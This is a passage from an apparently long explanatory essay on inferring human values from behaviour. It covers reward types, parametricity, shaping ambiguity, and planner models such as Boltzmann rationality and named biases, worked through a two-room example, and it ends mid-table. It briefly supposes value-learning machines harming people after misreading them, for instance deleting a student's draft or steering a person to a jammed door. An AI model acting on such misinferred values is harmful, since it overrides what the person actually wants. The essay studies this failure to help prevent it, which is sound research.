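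They also ran four small tests with simulated evaluators. A standard learner, which assumed that the evaluator saw everything, never found the best policy. A learner with the correct table of beliefs found it in three of the four tests. They attribute that learner's one failure to this kind of ambiguity, and one of its successes to luck, because the theory predicted ambiguity there too.

### Values built from features

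Lang and Forré think it is more realistic to assume that people judge events by a handful of features. In their model, an ontology λ gives the strength of each feature in each course of events. The value of a course of events is the sum of these strengths, each multiplied by how much the person likes the feature. Another function, ε, maps what the person sees to the strengths they believe are present.

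In the diamond example, let the features be "safe" and "gone", which the person likes to degrees a and b. A screen that shows the diamond has believed strengths (0.9, 0.1), and an empty screen has (0, 1). If the person rates the diamond picture at 0.9 and the empty screen at 0, then 0.9a + 0.1b = 0.9 and b = 0, so a = 1. This rules out the theft-loving interpretation, which requires the person to enjoy a theft behind a hacked camera but not one in plain view, because these features can't express that difference.

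This framework also gives a precise account of what a translation must do. A hat marks the machine's own version of a function. Lang and Forré consider linear translations Ψ from the machine's features to the person's, with two conditions:

Ψ ∘ λ̂ = λ (it translates what happened correctly)

Ψ ∘ ε̂ = ε (it translates what the person believes correctly)

If some Ψ meets both conditions, the machine's model can express any values that the person's own model can. If feedback also leaves no ambiguity in the machine's model, the values that fit the feedback are the correct ones, even though no one told the machine the person's real features. Lang and Forré suggest that large AI models might supply suitable features, but they present this as a proposal for future experiments. A type check can't test either condition, because both concern what the functions return, and Ψ has the same signature whether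 its translations are right or wrong.

### Why the degenerate solution passes the check

A type signature also can't rule out the answer "whatever they do is what they want". In the two-room example, this answer is R_π, which rewards moving. A more useful answer would reward being in room B, but both have the type S × A → ℝ.

Wadler (1989) explains in *Theorems for free!* that a type is usually read as a set. The type A → B corresponds to a set of functions from A to B, and a type check tests only whether a function belongs to that set. All 16 reward functions and all 4.3 billion planners in our count for the two rooms belong to the right sets, so the check rules out none of them.

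Lang and Forré find a degenerate solution of this sort in their own framework. Any person can be described with a single feature called "goodness". The ontology assigns each course of events an amount of goodness, and the person likes goodness to degree 1. This model fits any values and any feedback, and it has the correct type. It's useless because nobody could write down its ontology without already knowing what the person values. Lang and Forré set it aside by requiring a model that is easier to know than the values themselves and makes the values easy to work out from feedback. They describe these requirements as philosophical assumptions, and their theorems also hold for the goodness model.

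A designer could choose a smaller set of reward functions, for example by allowing rewards to depend on states but not actions. One could also track types through every step of the learning program, though the argument would then apply only to that program. But programming languages have types that reveal much more about a function than S × A → ℝ does.

### Programs that treat all values alike

Some functions work on data of any type. A program that reverses a list, for example, does the same thing to a list of letters as to a list of numbers. Programmers call such functions polymorphic and write the signature as

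reverse: ∀X. List(X) → List(X)

where ∀X means "for every type X". The program knows nothing about the items, so it can only move them around, drop them or repeat them. It therefore makes no difference whether we convert the items before or after running it. If we reverse a, b, c and then replace each letter with its standard computer code, we get 99, 98, 97. We get the same list if we replace the letters first and then reverse.

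Wadler shows how to derive a rule like this from the type alone. His rule for lists doesn't cover a function that removes odd numbers, because that function has to inspect its items and so has the narrower type List(Number) → List(Number). The function does break the rule. If we remove the odd numbers from 1, 2, 3 and then add one to what remains, we get 3. If we add one first, we get 2, 3, 4, and removing the odd numbers leaves 2 and 4.

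These rules can be very strict. Suppose f has the type ∀X. X → X, which means that it takes a thing of any type and returns a thing of the same type. Wadler's rule for this type is

a(f(x)) = f(a(x)) for every function a

Choose the function a that turns everything into some fixed thing c. The left side is then c and the right side is f(c), so f(c) = c. Since c could be anything, f must return whatever it receives. Only one function has this type, whereas infinitely many have the type Number → Number. (The rule needs a small correction for languages in which programs can run for ever.)

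The general principle is parametricity. A chapter of Cambridge course notes, *Parametricity*, presents it as the counterpart of abstraction, which hides the inside of a program from the outside world. Parametricity hides the outside world from the program.

### Swapping the rooms

A designer might hope that a type this strict would leave only sensible learners. Let L be a program that takes a person's policy, returns a reward function, and treats the rooms as values of an unknown type:

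L: ∀X. (X → Action) → (X × Action → ℝ)

Wadler doesn't discuss human values, and what follows is an illustration of his theorem rather than a published result about value learning.

L may need to check whether two rooms are the same room, for instance to count visits. Wadler shows that adding an equality test weakens the theorem, so that it holds only for conversions that keep different things different, that is, renamings. Swapping the names A and B is a renaming, so if we swap them in the policy, L must return the same scores with the names swapped.

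The person's policy is "in A, move; in B, move". After the swap it is "in B, move; in A, move", which is the same policy. L therefore returns the same reward function as before, and swapping the names in that reward function must leave it unchanged:

L(π)(A, move) = L(π)(B, move)

L(π)(A, stay) = L(π)(B, stay)

L can't output a preference for room B, even if the person has one. A map of the building wouldn't help, because swapping the names of two connected rooms leaves the map unchanged too.

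Of the 16 reward functions that use only 0 and 1, the four that meet both conditions are degenerate. They reward nothing, moving, staying, or everything. These describe, respectively, a person who moves from habit, one who wants to move, a perverse one who wants to stay, and one who is happy whatever happens. The 12 that fail include the ones a helper could have used, such as the one in which a restless person wants to be in room B and its opposite, in which they want to be in room A.

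A stricter version has an even more awkward result. Suppose that L has no equality test for rooms, and that the actions are also values of an unknown type, which L can test for equality and nothing more. To score action a in room s, L can look up what the person does there, π(s), and check whether it matches a. It has no other information to go on. So it must return some number u when they match and some number v when they don't:

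L(π)(s, a) = v + (u − v) · R_π(s, a)

If u equals v, every action earns the same, which is equivalent to a reward of zero. If u is greater than v, the reward is a rescaled R_π, and if u is less than v, it is a rescaled −R_π. Zero, R_π and −R_π are the reward functions in Armstrong and Mindermann's three degenerate pairs. This result holds for any number of rooms and actions. It also helps explain why those pairs have such short programs. One recipe produces them for any person in any world, because it uses no information about what the rooms or actions are.

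A designer could also do the reverse and reject every reward function that a program blind to names could have produced. This one rule would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but it would also reject the correct reward function for someone who really does pace between rooms for exercise. And it would fail to reject the variant with one mistake on a Tuesday in March, because only a program that can single out that Tuesday could produce it.

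### Breaking the tie

A learner L that ignores names can still discover some preferences. Suppose the person goes to room B and stays there, so that their policy is "in A, move; in B, stay". Swapping the names gives a different policy, so L can score the rooms differently. It fails to find a preference between them only when the policy, like the rooms, is unchanged by the swap.

Researchers who build neural networks for physics and chemistry face the same limit. They often use equivariant networks, in which, for example, rotating the input rotates the output in the same way. *Equivariant Symmetry Breaking Sets* (2024) states that in general the output must have at least as much symmetry as the input. This rule may be closely connected to Wadler's theorem, since *Mathematical foundations for symmetric programming and reasoning* (2026) suggests that some results like his might have proofs based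 on symmetry, though it leaves this for others to explore.

*Artificial Intelligence for Science in Quantum, Atomistic, and Continuum Systems* (2023) describes two ways to respond when the right answer has less symmetry than the input. One is to accept that several answers are equally valid and return them all. For the two rooms, the learner would return "prefers A or prefers B", which is accurate but doesn't tell a helper which door to lock. The other is to conclude that some information is missing and supply it. According to the survey, a network's errors during training can indicate what kind of information is needed. But measuring those errors requires correct answers, which a value learner doesn't have.

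For the two rooms, the missing information might be that room B has a bed and the person has been awake since yesterday, plus the normative assumption that tired people usually want to lie down. A learner that uses this information can't treat "bed" as an interchangeable name. Wadler's theorem allows such fixed meanings, because it treats basic types like numbers as constants and doesn't require a program to behave the same way when someone renames them. A signature could therefore record that the learner is allowed to use information about furniture, but not that tired people usually want to lie down. Someone would have to add that assumption to the program or find data from which the program could learn it.

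Sometimes it is right to ignore a difference. Lang and Forré describe a tiny world of four squares, with a movable hand and a fixed button. The person wants the hand to press the button, but views the scene from below and can't tell how high up anything is. The machine is given the fact that only pressing can earn a reward. If it allows every such reward function, it can't rule out one that rewards pressing in one position and penalises pressing in its mirror image, because the two positions look the same from below and the reward and penalty cancel out. If it allows only reward functions that give equal scores to positions related by a rotation or reflection, the person's feedback determines their values. This works because the person doesn't care which way round the scene is. The person who longs for room B does care which room they are in, so a similar restriction would hide their preference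 completely.

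## Does it help to limit what a reward may depend on?

R_π rewards a person for taking particular actions, so the simplest way to exclude it is to stop rewards from depending on actions. This changes the reward function's type from S × A → ℝ to S → ℝ. The reward then depends only on the person's current state, not on how they reached it.

Ng and Russell used rewards of this type in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes the choice of type as usually a formality when someone sets a machine a task. The choice matters more when a machine infers a reward from data, because using the narrower type then means assuming that the person doesn't care about anything it leaves out.

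### A reward for rooms

Suppose the person plans perfectly and gets a reward of R(A) for each hour that ends in room A and R(B) for each hour that ends in room B. We see them switch rooms every hour. Moving out of A is strictly better than staying only if R(B) > R(A), and moving out of B is strictly better only if R(A) > R(B). Both can't be true, so no reward of this type makes constant moving the single best policy.

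Let R(B) = 1, R(A) = 0 and γ = 0.9, and start the person in B. Staying there is worth 10, the best possible value. Moving every hour is worth 0 + 0.9 + 0 + 0.73 + …, or about 4.74, which means giving up more than half of the available reward, and a perfect planner wouldn't do that. (The earlier total of about 5.3 for the restless person also counted the hour in B before the first move.)

Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives the general rule behind Ng and Russell's result. If rewards depend only on the current state, the reward for this hour is the same whatever the person does, so only the future can favour one action over another. A policy π is therefore optimal exactly when

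Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) · V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) for every state s and action a

where P gives the chance of each next state s′ and V is the value of being there under the policy. The person's action must lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as any other action would. For someone who always moves, this requires V(B) ≥ V(A) and V(A) ≥ V(B), so the rooms must be equally valuable, and R(A) must equal R(B).

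Of the 16 reward functions that use only 0 and 1, just four depend on the room of arrival alone. Neither R_π nor its negative is among them.

### Three ways round the restriction

A constant reward still fits. If both rooms have the same reward, every policy is optimal, including always moving. *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) calls the task of finding one reward that fits trivial, because zero fits any policy. Ng and Russell's remedy was to pick the reward that most sharply separates the observed policy from other policies. That can't help with our pacing person, because only constant rewards fit. But a programmer who gets back only constants knows that the assumptions don't suit this person. Skalse and colleagues use a stricter assumption, that an optimal person takes every optimal action at least sometimes. Someone with no preference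 would then occasionally stay, and since our person never does, no state-only reward fits.

The designer might also let too much into the state. Suppose each state records the room and the person's last action, which gives four states, such as "in B, having just moved". A reward of 1 for having just moved has the type S → ℝ, and it makes constant moving strictly optimal, with a value of 10. This reward is R_π again. Skalse and colleagues note that any task with rewards for actions can be rewritten with state-only rewards by adding some auxiliary states. So the type S → ℝ rules out nothing until someone decides what S contains. This matters in practice because a robot's description of the world may well include speeds or a log of recent events.

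Finally, the argument assumed a perfect planner. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem holds for any type of reward, so if the planner can be chosen freely, every state-only reward fits every policy. Limiting rewards to states rules out the greedy and anti-greedy pairs, because both need a reward for actions. It still allows the indifferent planner with its zero reward, and it allows negated twins, because −R depends only on rooms whenever R does.

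Even with a perfect planner, the restriction catches only mistakes that don't consistently lead to the same outcome. Suppose the person goes to room B every evening and stays there because the television is there, then wishes every morning that they had gone to bed in A. R(B) = 1 fits this behaviour perfectly. For this policy, R_π and "wants to arrive in B" are the same function, since the action in π is always the one that ends in B. The useless answer "they want whatever they do" has become "they want whatever they end up with", as in the Doritos pantry example.

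### Caring how things are done

Limiting a reward to states rules out the degenerate reward, but it also rules out values that depend on how a state is reached. Someone who wants to win a race doesn't want a lift to the finishing line. People also care about keeping promises, about earning things instead of stealing them, and sometimes about walking for its own sake. In the two-room example, the limit excludes the true reward of the person who paces for exercise.

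The designer could make this person's reward expressible again by recording the last action in the state, but that would also make R_π expressible for everybody. Recording fitness instead would be safer. The model can then describe the pacing person as wanting to be fit, and a helper can use this information, perhaps by suggesting a run. But the designer has to know already that fitness is the sort of thing people want.

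Rewards for actions can't express everything either. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied Markov rewards, which may depend on the present state, the action and the next state but not on earlier events. They considered three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies and a ranking of courses of events. They proved that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can express. Their proof assumes a finite world, a fixed discount factor and policies without randomness.

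One of their examples has two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies take each action in exactly one state. In our rooms, this describes a person who wants one regular room and doesn't mind which. If settling in A and settling in B are both optimal wherever the person starts, then staying and moving are both optimal in each room, so moving back and forth forever is optimal too. Rewarding every stay comes close to capturing the preference, but it treats a person who starts in B and settles in A as having made a mistake.

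Abel and colleagues generated small random worlds, mostly with four states and three actions, and drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no matching reward, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also give an efficient method for checking whether a given task has a matching reward.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) examines three more classes of task that cause problems for Markovian rewards: tasks with several objectives, tasks that involve attitudes to risk, and "modal" tasks, which concern what could happen as well as what does. For example, a person who is content in room B may still want to be able to leave.

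Researchers have found ways to make rewards express more. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) cites later work by Abel's team that resolves a counterexample with a simple construction of new states. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, proves that a reward with several dimensions can express every set of deterministic policies except degenerate ones. These results help people who want to set a machine a task. But when a machine has to infer values, a more expressive reward also fits more of the behaviour that we would call a mistake.

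### What a known planner leaves open

Suppose now that we know the planner exactly. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, assume a person who maximises discounted reward plus a bonus for varied behaviour, which is λ times the entropy (a measure of unpredictability) of their choices. Such a person takes better actions more often but takes every action sometimes. The observer knows λ, γ, the transition function and the exact probability π(a | s) of each action in each state. Cao and colleagues prove that the rewards that fit are exactly those of the form

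R(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ · (average of v(s′) over the next states)

where v can be any function of the state. It is also the value function that the person would have under that reward. Behaviour therefore leaves one free number for every state. In the two rooms, it fixes two of the four rewards' degrees of freedom and leaves two. One of these is harmless, because it only adds the same constant to every reward.

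Setting v to zero gives R = λ log π, under which people want an action more the more often they take it. This is a smoothed R_π, and it fits anyone's behaviour. Cao and colleagues point out that many standard methods tacitly assume a constant v, which amounts to assuming that the person never thinks ahead. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) uses a log-policy reward to represent all the rewards that fit, and shows how a normalisation can select one. But a normalisation is a convention, so it doesn't identify the person's actual reward.

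The remaining freedom is potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for going from s to s′, where Φ can be any function of the state. After discounting, the person loses on leaving a state exactly what they gained on entering it, so the best policy stays the same. In this example, Φ(A) = 0, Φ(B) = 10 and γ = 0.9.

| The person's action | Likes being in B | The same reward after shaping |
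|---|---|---|
| Stays in A | 0 | 0 |
| Moves out of A | 0 | 9 |
| Stays in B | 1 | 0 |
| Moves out of B | 1 | −9 |

Under the shaped reward, the person loves entering B, hates leaving it and feels nothing while there. With λ = 1, both rewards predict that the person will choose B over A about 71% of the time from either room, so they also predict the same rate of errors.

The difference matters when the building changes. Suppose the door jams, so that a person who tries to move out of A stays in A. Someone who likes being in B should stay there. Under the shaped reward, however, their best plan is to leave B, for a reward of −9, and then push at the jammed door forever, for a reward of 9 an hour. That plan is worth −9 + 0.9 × 90 = 72, while staying in B is worth 0. A helper that had learned the shaped reward would lead the person out of the room they like and leave them at the jammed door.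 *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves more generally that, for rewards of type S × A → ℝ, knowing the reward up to shaping isn't enough for new environments, and the learner has to know it up to a constant.

Recent work has not removed this ambiguity. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that it remains no matter how rich the data are. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result from finite worlds to much more general ones, where the reward can also vary freely on events with zero probability. In games, where what one player does depends on the other, *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) replaces exact recovery with the weaker goal of finding a reward that leads to approximately the same best responses.

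### What the narrower type achieves

If the planner is known, restricting rewards to states helps a lot. The shaped reward in the table depends on actions, so the type S → ℝ excludes it. According to the 2026 lecture note, state-only rewards are in general known up to a constant if and only if Φ must be constant whenever Φ(s) − γ · (average of Φ(s′)) is the same for every action. In the two rooms, the person can always choose which room comes next, so Φ(A) must equal Φ(B), and the condition holds.

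The restriction also makes the model refutable. A state-action reward can fit any behaviour of this noisy kind, but Cao and colleagues show that a state-only reward exists only if certain equations have a solution. For the two rooms, the equations reduce to

(odds of moving when in A) × (odds of moving when in B) = 1

A state-only reward can fit a person who leaves room A nine times in ten only if they leave room B one time in ten. With γ = 0.9 and λ = 1, room B is then worth about 2.44 more per hour than room A. No state-only reward fits a person who leaves each room 99% of the time, because their odds of leaving are 99 in both rooms and the two odds would have to be reciprocals.

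A programmer could sensibly stop at this point and question the assumptions. Cao and colleagues suggest another response, choosing the v that comes closest to solving the equations and accepting a reward that depends slightly on actions. For the person who moves 99% of the time, this gives the two rooms the same value. The formula then returns λ log π, the degenerate solution that the constraint excluded before the programmer relaxed it.

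### Watching in more than one setting

An observer may still be able to recover rewards for actions by watching an agent act on the same wants under different conditions. Cao and colleagues prove that two settings with different discount factors or transition functions are enough, if they differ in the right way. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that neither setting exposes a change to the reward if shaping it with one Φ in the first setting and another in the second can produce the same new reward.

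An impatient person with γ = 0.5 and the same wants as the patient one in the table would choose B about 62% of the time if they like being in B. If the shaped reward is the true one, they would choose B about 99% of the time, because they want the 9 now and care less about what follows. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns the requirement into a matrix test that a computer can run. It also notes that two discount factors in one environment identify a state-action reward under exactly the condition that lets one person's behaviour identify a state-only reward. The two rooms meet this condition. Observing a second person can therefore replace the restriction on the type, but only if both people want the same things and the observer knows how patient each one is.

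The machine also has to use the right discount factor. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that a reward learned up to shaping under one discount factor can give the wrong policy under another. If Φ(B) is −10 instead of 10, the rewards in the table become 0, −9, 2 and 11. These rewards fit the same patient person, but a machine that planned with γ = 0.5 would take that person out of B and keep them in A.

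A deadline can serve the same purpose as a second setting. Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study worlds without chance in which the person has a fixed number of steps and a reward that doesn't change over time. In the final hour, someone who likes being in B gains nothing by moving there, because the time in B would come after the deadline. Someone with the shaped reward still moves there to get the 9. Kim and colleagues prove that, where every part of the world can be reached from every other, a long enough deadline identifies the reward up to a constant if and only if the lengths of the possible round trips have no common factor above 1. An option to stay put is enough, since it is a round trip of length 1. They advise a neuroscientist who wants to know what a mouse values to build a maze where the mouse can stand still.

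Some preferences can't be learned from behavior, however many people the machine observes. Rolland and colleagues prove this for environments with an exogenous variable, one that nobody's actions affect. If the weather is part of the state, for example, no choice between rooms reveals how much a person likes sunshine. This does no harm while nobody can affect the weather, but a helper that could move the person to another city would need to know. However, the survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a proof that a reward learned from sufficiently varied environments will carry over to new ones even when part of it remains unknown.

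There may also be no single reward to find. Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a matching reward in each of several environments even though no single reward works in all of them.

### Outcomes and comparisons

Skalse and colleagues also allow a reward to depend on the outcome of an action, so its type is S × A × S → ℝ. This adds another ambiguity. Suppose the door out of A sticks half the time. A person who gets 1 for reaching B and 0 for failing expects 0.5 from each attempt, and so does a person who gets 0 for reaching B and 1 for failing. They behave identically until someone repairs the door. Skalse and colleagues prove that when the outcome probabilities change, the old behaviour places no limit on the learned reward's average for the affected actions. The narrower types S × A → ℝ and S → ℝ remove this ambiguity because rewards of these types can't depend on an action's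 outcome.

They also worked out what other kinds of data leave open, assuming unlimited data and a correct model of how the person produced them.

| What the machine learns from | What stays unknown |
|---|---|
| A person who acts optimally | Any change that leaves the same actions optimal |
| A person who errs in a known way | Shaping, and shifts of reward between outcomes |
| Noisy comparisons of complete histories | Shaping with equal Φ for all starting states, and rewards for unreachable events |
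| Choices between lotteries over complete histories | The same, and the scale of the rewards |
| Noisy comparisons of pieces of any length | Rewards for impossible events |

Comparisons of short pieces reveal the most because they separate one hour's reward from everything that follows. In the simplest noisy model, a person who values an hour in B at 1 will prefer it to nothing 73% of the time, while a person with the shaped reward will choose each option half the time. People who sometimes make mistakes reveal more than people who never do, because the frequency of their mistakes shows how much better one option is, not only which is better. Skalse and colleagues warn that this inference depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. The method also requires asking people whether they would prefer an hour in room B to no hour, a question few people have practice answering.

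### Choosing the features

A designer can restrict rewards further by building them from a few weighted features, as in Lang and Forré's model, so that the machine only has to learn the weights. Rolland and colleagues show that fewer features make the weights easier to identify, and add that the resulting reward is easier to interpret.

Another option is to require only that the reward be simple in some way. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses sparsity, meaning that most rewards are zero, and low rank, meaning that a few patterns generate the whole table. In a world as small as the two rooms, sparsity doesn't narrow down the possible rewards much. For the person who likes being in B, a reward needs at least two non-zero entries to fit, and six rewards fit with exactly two. These include a liking for B, a dislike of A, and the shaped reward with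 its 9 and −9.

When a reward may depend only on named features, the inferred reward depends heavily on which features are named. Suppose that the features are "in room B" and "moved", with γ = 0.9 and λ = 1, and that the person leaves A 99% of the time and B 90% of the time. Only one pair of weights fits this behavior, about 2.4 for being in B and 3.4 for moving. If "in room B" were the only feature, no weight would fit, because the odds of leaving A and the odds of leaving B would have to multiply to 1, and they don't. Adding "moved" makes the model fit by assuming that the person likes moving. A helper that accepted these weights would hold the door open, since pacing between the rooms earns an average reward of about 4.6 an hour and sitting in B earns only 2.4. If the person wants only to be in B and keeps leaving by mistake, no choice of features will let the machine infer this unless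 its planner allows for that mistake.

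## Does it help to limit how people are assumed to plan?

Someone who wants to be in room B but keeps leaving it by mistake has an ordinary reward function and a faulty planner. A machine can find that reward function only if its set of possible planners includes ones that make such mistakes. But if the set includes every possible planner, every reward function fits the person's behavior again, so the designer needs a set somewhere in between.

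In programming, a refinement type is a type with a condition attached, such as "number greater than zero". All planners have the type p: rewards → policies, and one refinement is "planners that take better actions more often". The original type can't express this condition because it doesn't specify which policy the planner returns for each reward. Researchers have tried refinements ranging from perfectly rational planners to planners that a neural network learns from data.

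### Perfect planners

The strictest common assumption is that people always act optimally. Of the 4.3 billion planners we counted for the two rooms, only 256 return an optimal policy for all 16 reward functions (with γ = 0.9), and these differ only in how they break ties. The assumption rules out habit and perversity as general explanations.

It also excludes the truth about the restless person. Seven of the 16 reward functions make constant moving optimal, including R_π, which rewards moving. None of the seven simply rewards being in B or being in A.

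When the true planner lies outside the set the machine considers, the model is misspecified. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) studied how far a person can depart from the assumed planner before the learned reward function leads to the wrong behaviour. They treated the assumed planner as a function from rewards to policies, so their results apply to any algorithm that relies on that assumption. They proved that the assumption of optimality tolerates no misspecification.

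### Noisy planners

A looser and very common assumption is Boltzmann rationality, whose formula comes from statistical physics:

π(a | s) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward the person can expect if they take action a in state s and act well afterwards. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Better actions are more likely, but every action has some chance. β measures how reliably the person chooses. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they approach perfect rationality.

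Suppose the person gets a reward of R_A for each hour that ends in room A and R_B for each hour that ends in room B, and they choose B 80% of the time. Both rooms offer the same options for the next hour, so only the present hour's reward affects the choice. The odds of choosing B are 0.8/0.2 = 4, which gives

β(R_B − R_A) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39

The data fix this product but neither of its factors.

| β | R_B − R_A | What the person is like |
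|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1.39 | Prefers A, but usually picks the worse room |
| 0.1 | 13.9 | Strongly prefers B, but chooses erratically |
| 1 | 1.39 | Prefers B, and chooses fairly reliably |
| 10 | 0.14 | Slightly prefers B, and chooses carefully |

Requiring β to be greater than zero removes the first row, which is the third row with its signs flipped. This one condition on the planner is enough to determine which room the person prefers, but not how strongly.

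A machine that helps only one person can tolerate this. Skalse and Abate prove that a machine with the wrong positive β still ranks every policy correctly, because the error only rescales the rewards. But the strength of preferences matters when two people want the same thing. If both choose B 80% of the time and only one can have it, the erratic chooser in the table may care a hundred times more than the careful one, and the machine can't tell this from their choices.

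Assuming Boltzmann rationality can also work when the person actually follows some other rule. Skalse and Abate prove that the best policies under the learned reward function will still be the right ones as long as the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often, whatever the exact pattern of their mistakes. This guarantee covers only the environment in which the machine watched the person, but its assumption about people is mild.

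The assumption that mistakes are random noise fails when people's most common choice is the mistake. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model that makes this assumption will predict the person's behaviour very well but infer that they want to smoke.

### Named biases

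To handle the smoker, the designer can add a particular mistake to the planner. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, do this systematically by altering an equation that a perfect planner solves, known as the Bellman equation:

V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · (r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′))

In the equation, the value of a state is the reward from the best available action plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the possible outcomes. People can get any part of the equation wrong.

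| Bias | What changes in the equation |
|---|---|
| Noise | An average that favours better actions replaces the maximum |
| Illusion of control | Each probability P becomes Pⁿ, rescaled to add up to 1, so a large n makes likely outcomes look certain |
| Optimism or pessimism | Good outcomes look more likely than they are, or bad ones do |
| Loss aversion | Losses count for more than gains of the same size |
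| Duration neglect | The best single moment replaces the sum of all moments |
| Short-sightedness | γ is too small, or the person looks only a few steps ahead |
| Hyperbolic discounting | The discount is steep for short delays and shallow for long ones |

Each row describes a family of planners with one unknown number, such as n or γ. A machine given the correct row only has to estimate that number and the rewards.

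Evans and colleagues combined several of these biases in an early model that describes a person by their beliefs, their preferences, the noise in their choices and how they discount the future. Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward d days away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value. With k = 1, $100 today counts as 100 and $110 tomorrow as only 55, so the person takes the $100. But $100 in 30 days counts as about 3.2 and $110 in 31 days as about 3.4, so the same person initially prefers to wait for the $110, then switches to the $100 when day 30 arrives.

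Some people foresee this change of mind and others don't. In one of the paper's examples, Alice sets off for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop, and goes in. Beth has similar tastes but foresees the temptation, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop. Given the information that Alice discounts in this way and doesn't foresee her change of mind, the machine can infer that she values the café more than the doughnuts, since she set out for it, but not much more, since she didn't walk past the shop.

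Evans and colleagues compared such inferences with human judgements. They showed 120 people two walks that suggested a liking for the café, followed by walks like Alice's or Beth's. People gave the highest ratings to the explanations that Alice gave in to temptation and that Beth avoided it. Another 71 people wrote their own explanations, without seeing the first two walks or being told that the walker knew which places were open. They more often suggested false beliefs or a simple preference, for example that Beth was heading for a noodle shop and found it closed. The three most likely kinds of explanation were the same for the model and the participants.

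In the last experiment, a walker chose the doughnut shop twice and the café once. The model gave a 59% probability that the walker preferred the café, and 54% of the 50 participants agreed. A model without time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts and had to treat the café visit as noise. The human result is weak evidence, because 54% is within the stated 7-point margin of error of an even split. The usual 95% margin for 50 yes-or-no answers would be closer to 14 points.

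Agreement with human judges also can't show that either the model or the judges are right, because the walker was fictional and had no true preference to discover. The experiments support the claim that the model contains some of the normative assumptions people use to explain each other's behaviour. This may be what a designer wants, but the assumptions came from the designer's choice of biases, not from the walks. Evans and colleagues list finding another standard of comparison as a priority.

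### Irrational people can reveal more

Chan and colleagues found that a machine that knows people's biases can sometimes learn more from biased people than from perfectly rational ones. They simulated people whose true rewards they knew, and measured how much probability a machine gave to those rewards after watching. In 20 small random worlds with 64 possible reward functions, every bias except loss aversion had at least one strength at which the person revealed more than a perfectly rational one. This comparison uses the best strength for each bias, and many other strengths made the person harder to learn from.

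Their driving simulation shows why this happens. A machine watches a driver merge into traffic and must infer which of four reward functions the driver has. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whichever reward function they had. The machine's average error was 1.383, compared with about 1.386 (the natural logarithm of 4) if it had not watched. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead behaved differently when they cared a lot about speed, leaving the road to overtake the car in front. This difference cut the error to 0.690, roughly what it would have been after the answer to one well-chosen yes-or-no question.

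Noise can help too, because if we know β, we can infer how strong someone's preference is from how often they make mistakes. Chan and colleagues prove that in some worlds with a single choice between two actions, we can identify the reward function completely from noisy behaviour but learn nothing about it from rational behaviour.

All of this requires the machine to have the right model of how people plan. When the simulated people had systematic biases and the machine assumed only Boltzmann noise, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its starting beliefs. For example, if a short-sighted person walks to a small nearby reward because they haven't noticed a larger one further away, the machine infers that the larger one can't be much better.

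An approximately correct model of how a person plans was often good enough. A machine given the type of bias but not its strength usually did better than one that modeled the person's mistakes as random. So did a machine that modeled the person as discounting the future too steeply when they actually looked only a few steps ahead.

### Learning the planner from data

Assuming the wrong bias can do harm too. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline after several late nights. The student underestimated the work, as people often do. But a machine that assumes the student's only bias is favoring short-term rewards might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night, and delete the draft so that the student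 can do it again.

So Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner instead of choosing it. They write its type as

D: (worlds × rewards) → (states → probabilities of actions)

and acknowledge that the type alone excludes nothing. They therefore add the requirement that a person plans in the same way in similar worlds. This gives the machine many examples of one planner at work, which Armstrong and Mindermann's set-up lacks. But negated twins still fit.

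To exclude them, Shah's team tried two further assumptions. In the first, the machine is told what the person wants in some of the worlds and learns the planner from those. The second assumes that the person is close to optimal, so a neural network first learns to imitate simulated perfect planners, then adjusts its planner and reward estimates together to fit the person's behaviour.

They tested these methods on 12 kinds of simulated people in random 14-by-14 mazes, where seven squares carried a reward or a penalty. Each method learned from 8,000 demonstrations. Its score was the share of the maximum possible reward that a perfect planner could collect using the inferred reward function.

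Averaged over all 12 kinds of people, learning the planner worked better than assuming the wrong one. The learned planners scored 89.5% with some known rewards and 86.4% with the near-optimal start. The same kind of network scored 79.7% with Boltzmann noise assumed and 67.0% with perfect rationality assumed.

The results for people who really were optimal show how little this success had to do with predicting behaviour.

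| Method | Share of the maximum reward | Actions predicted in new mazes |
|---|---|---|
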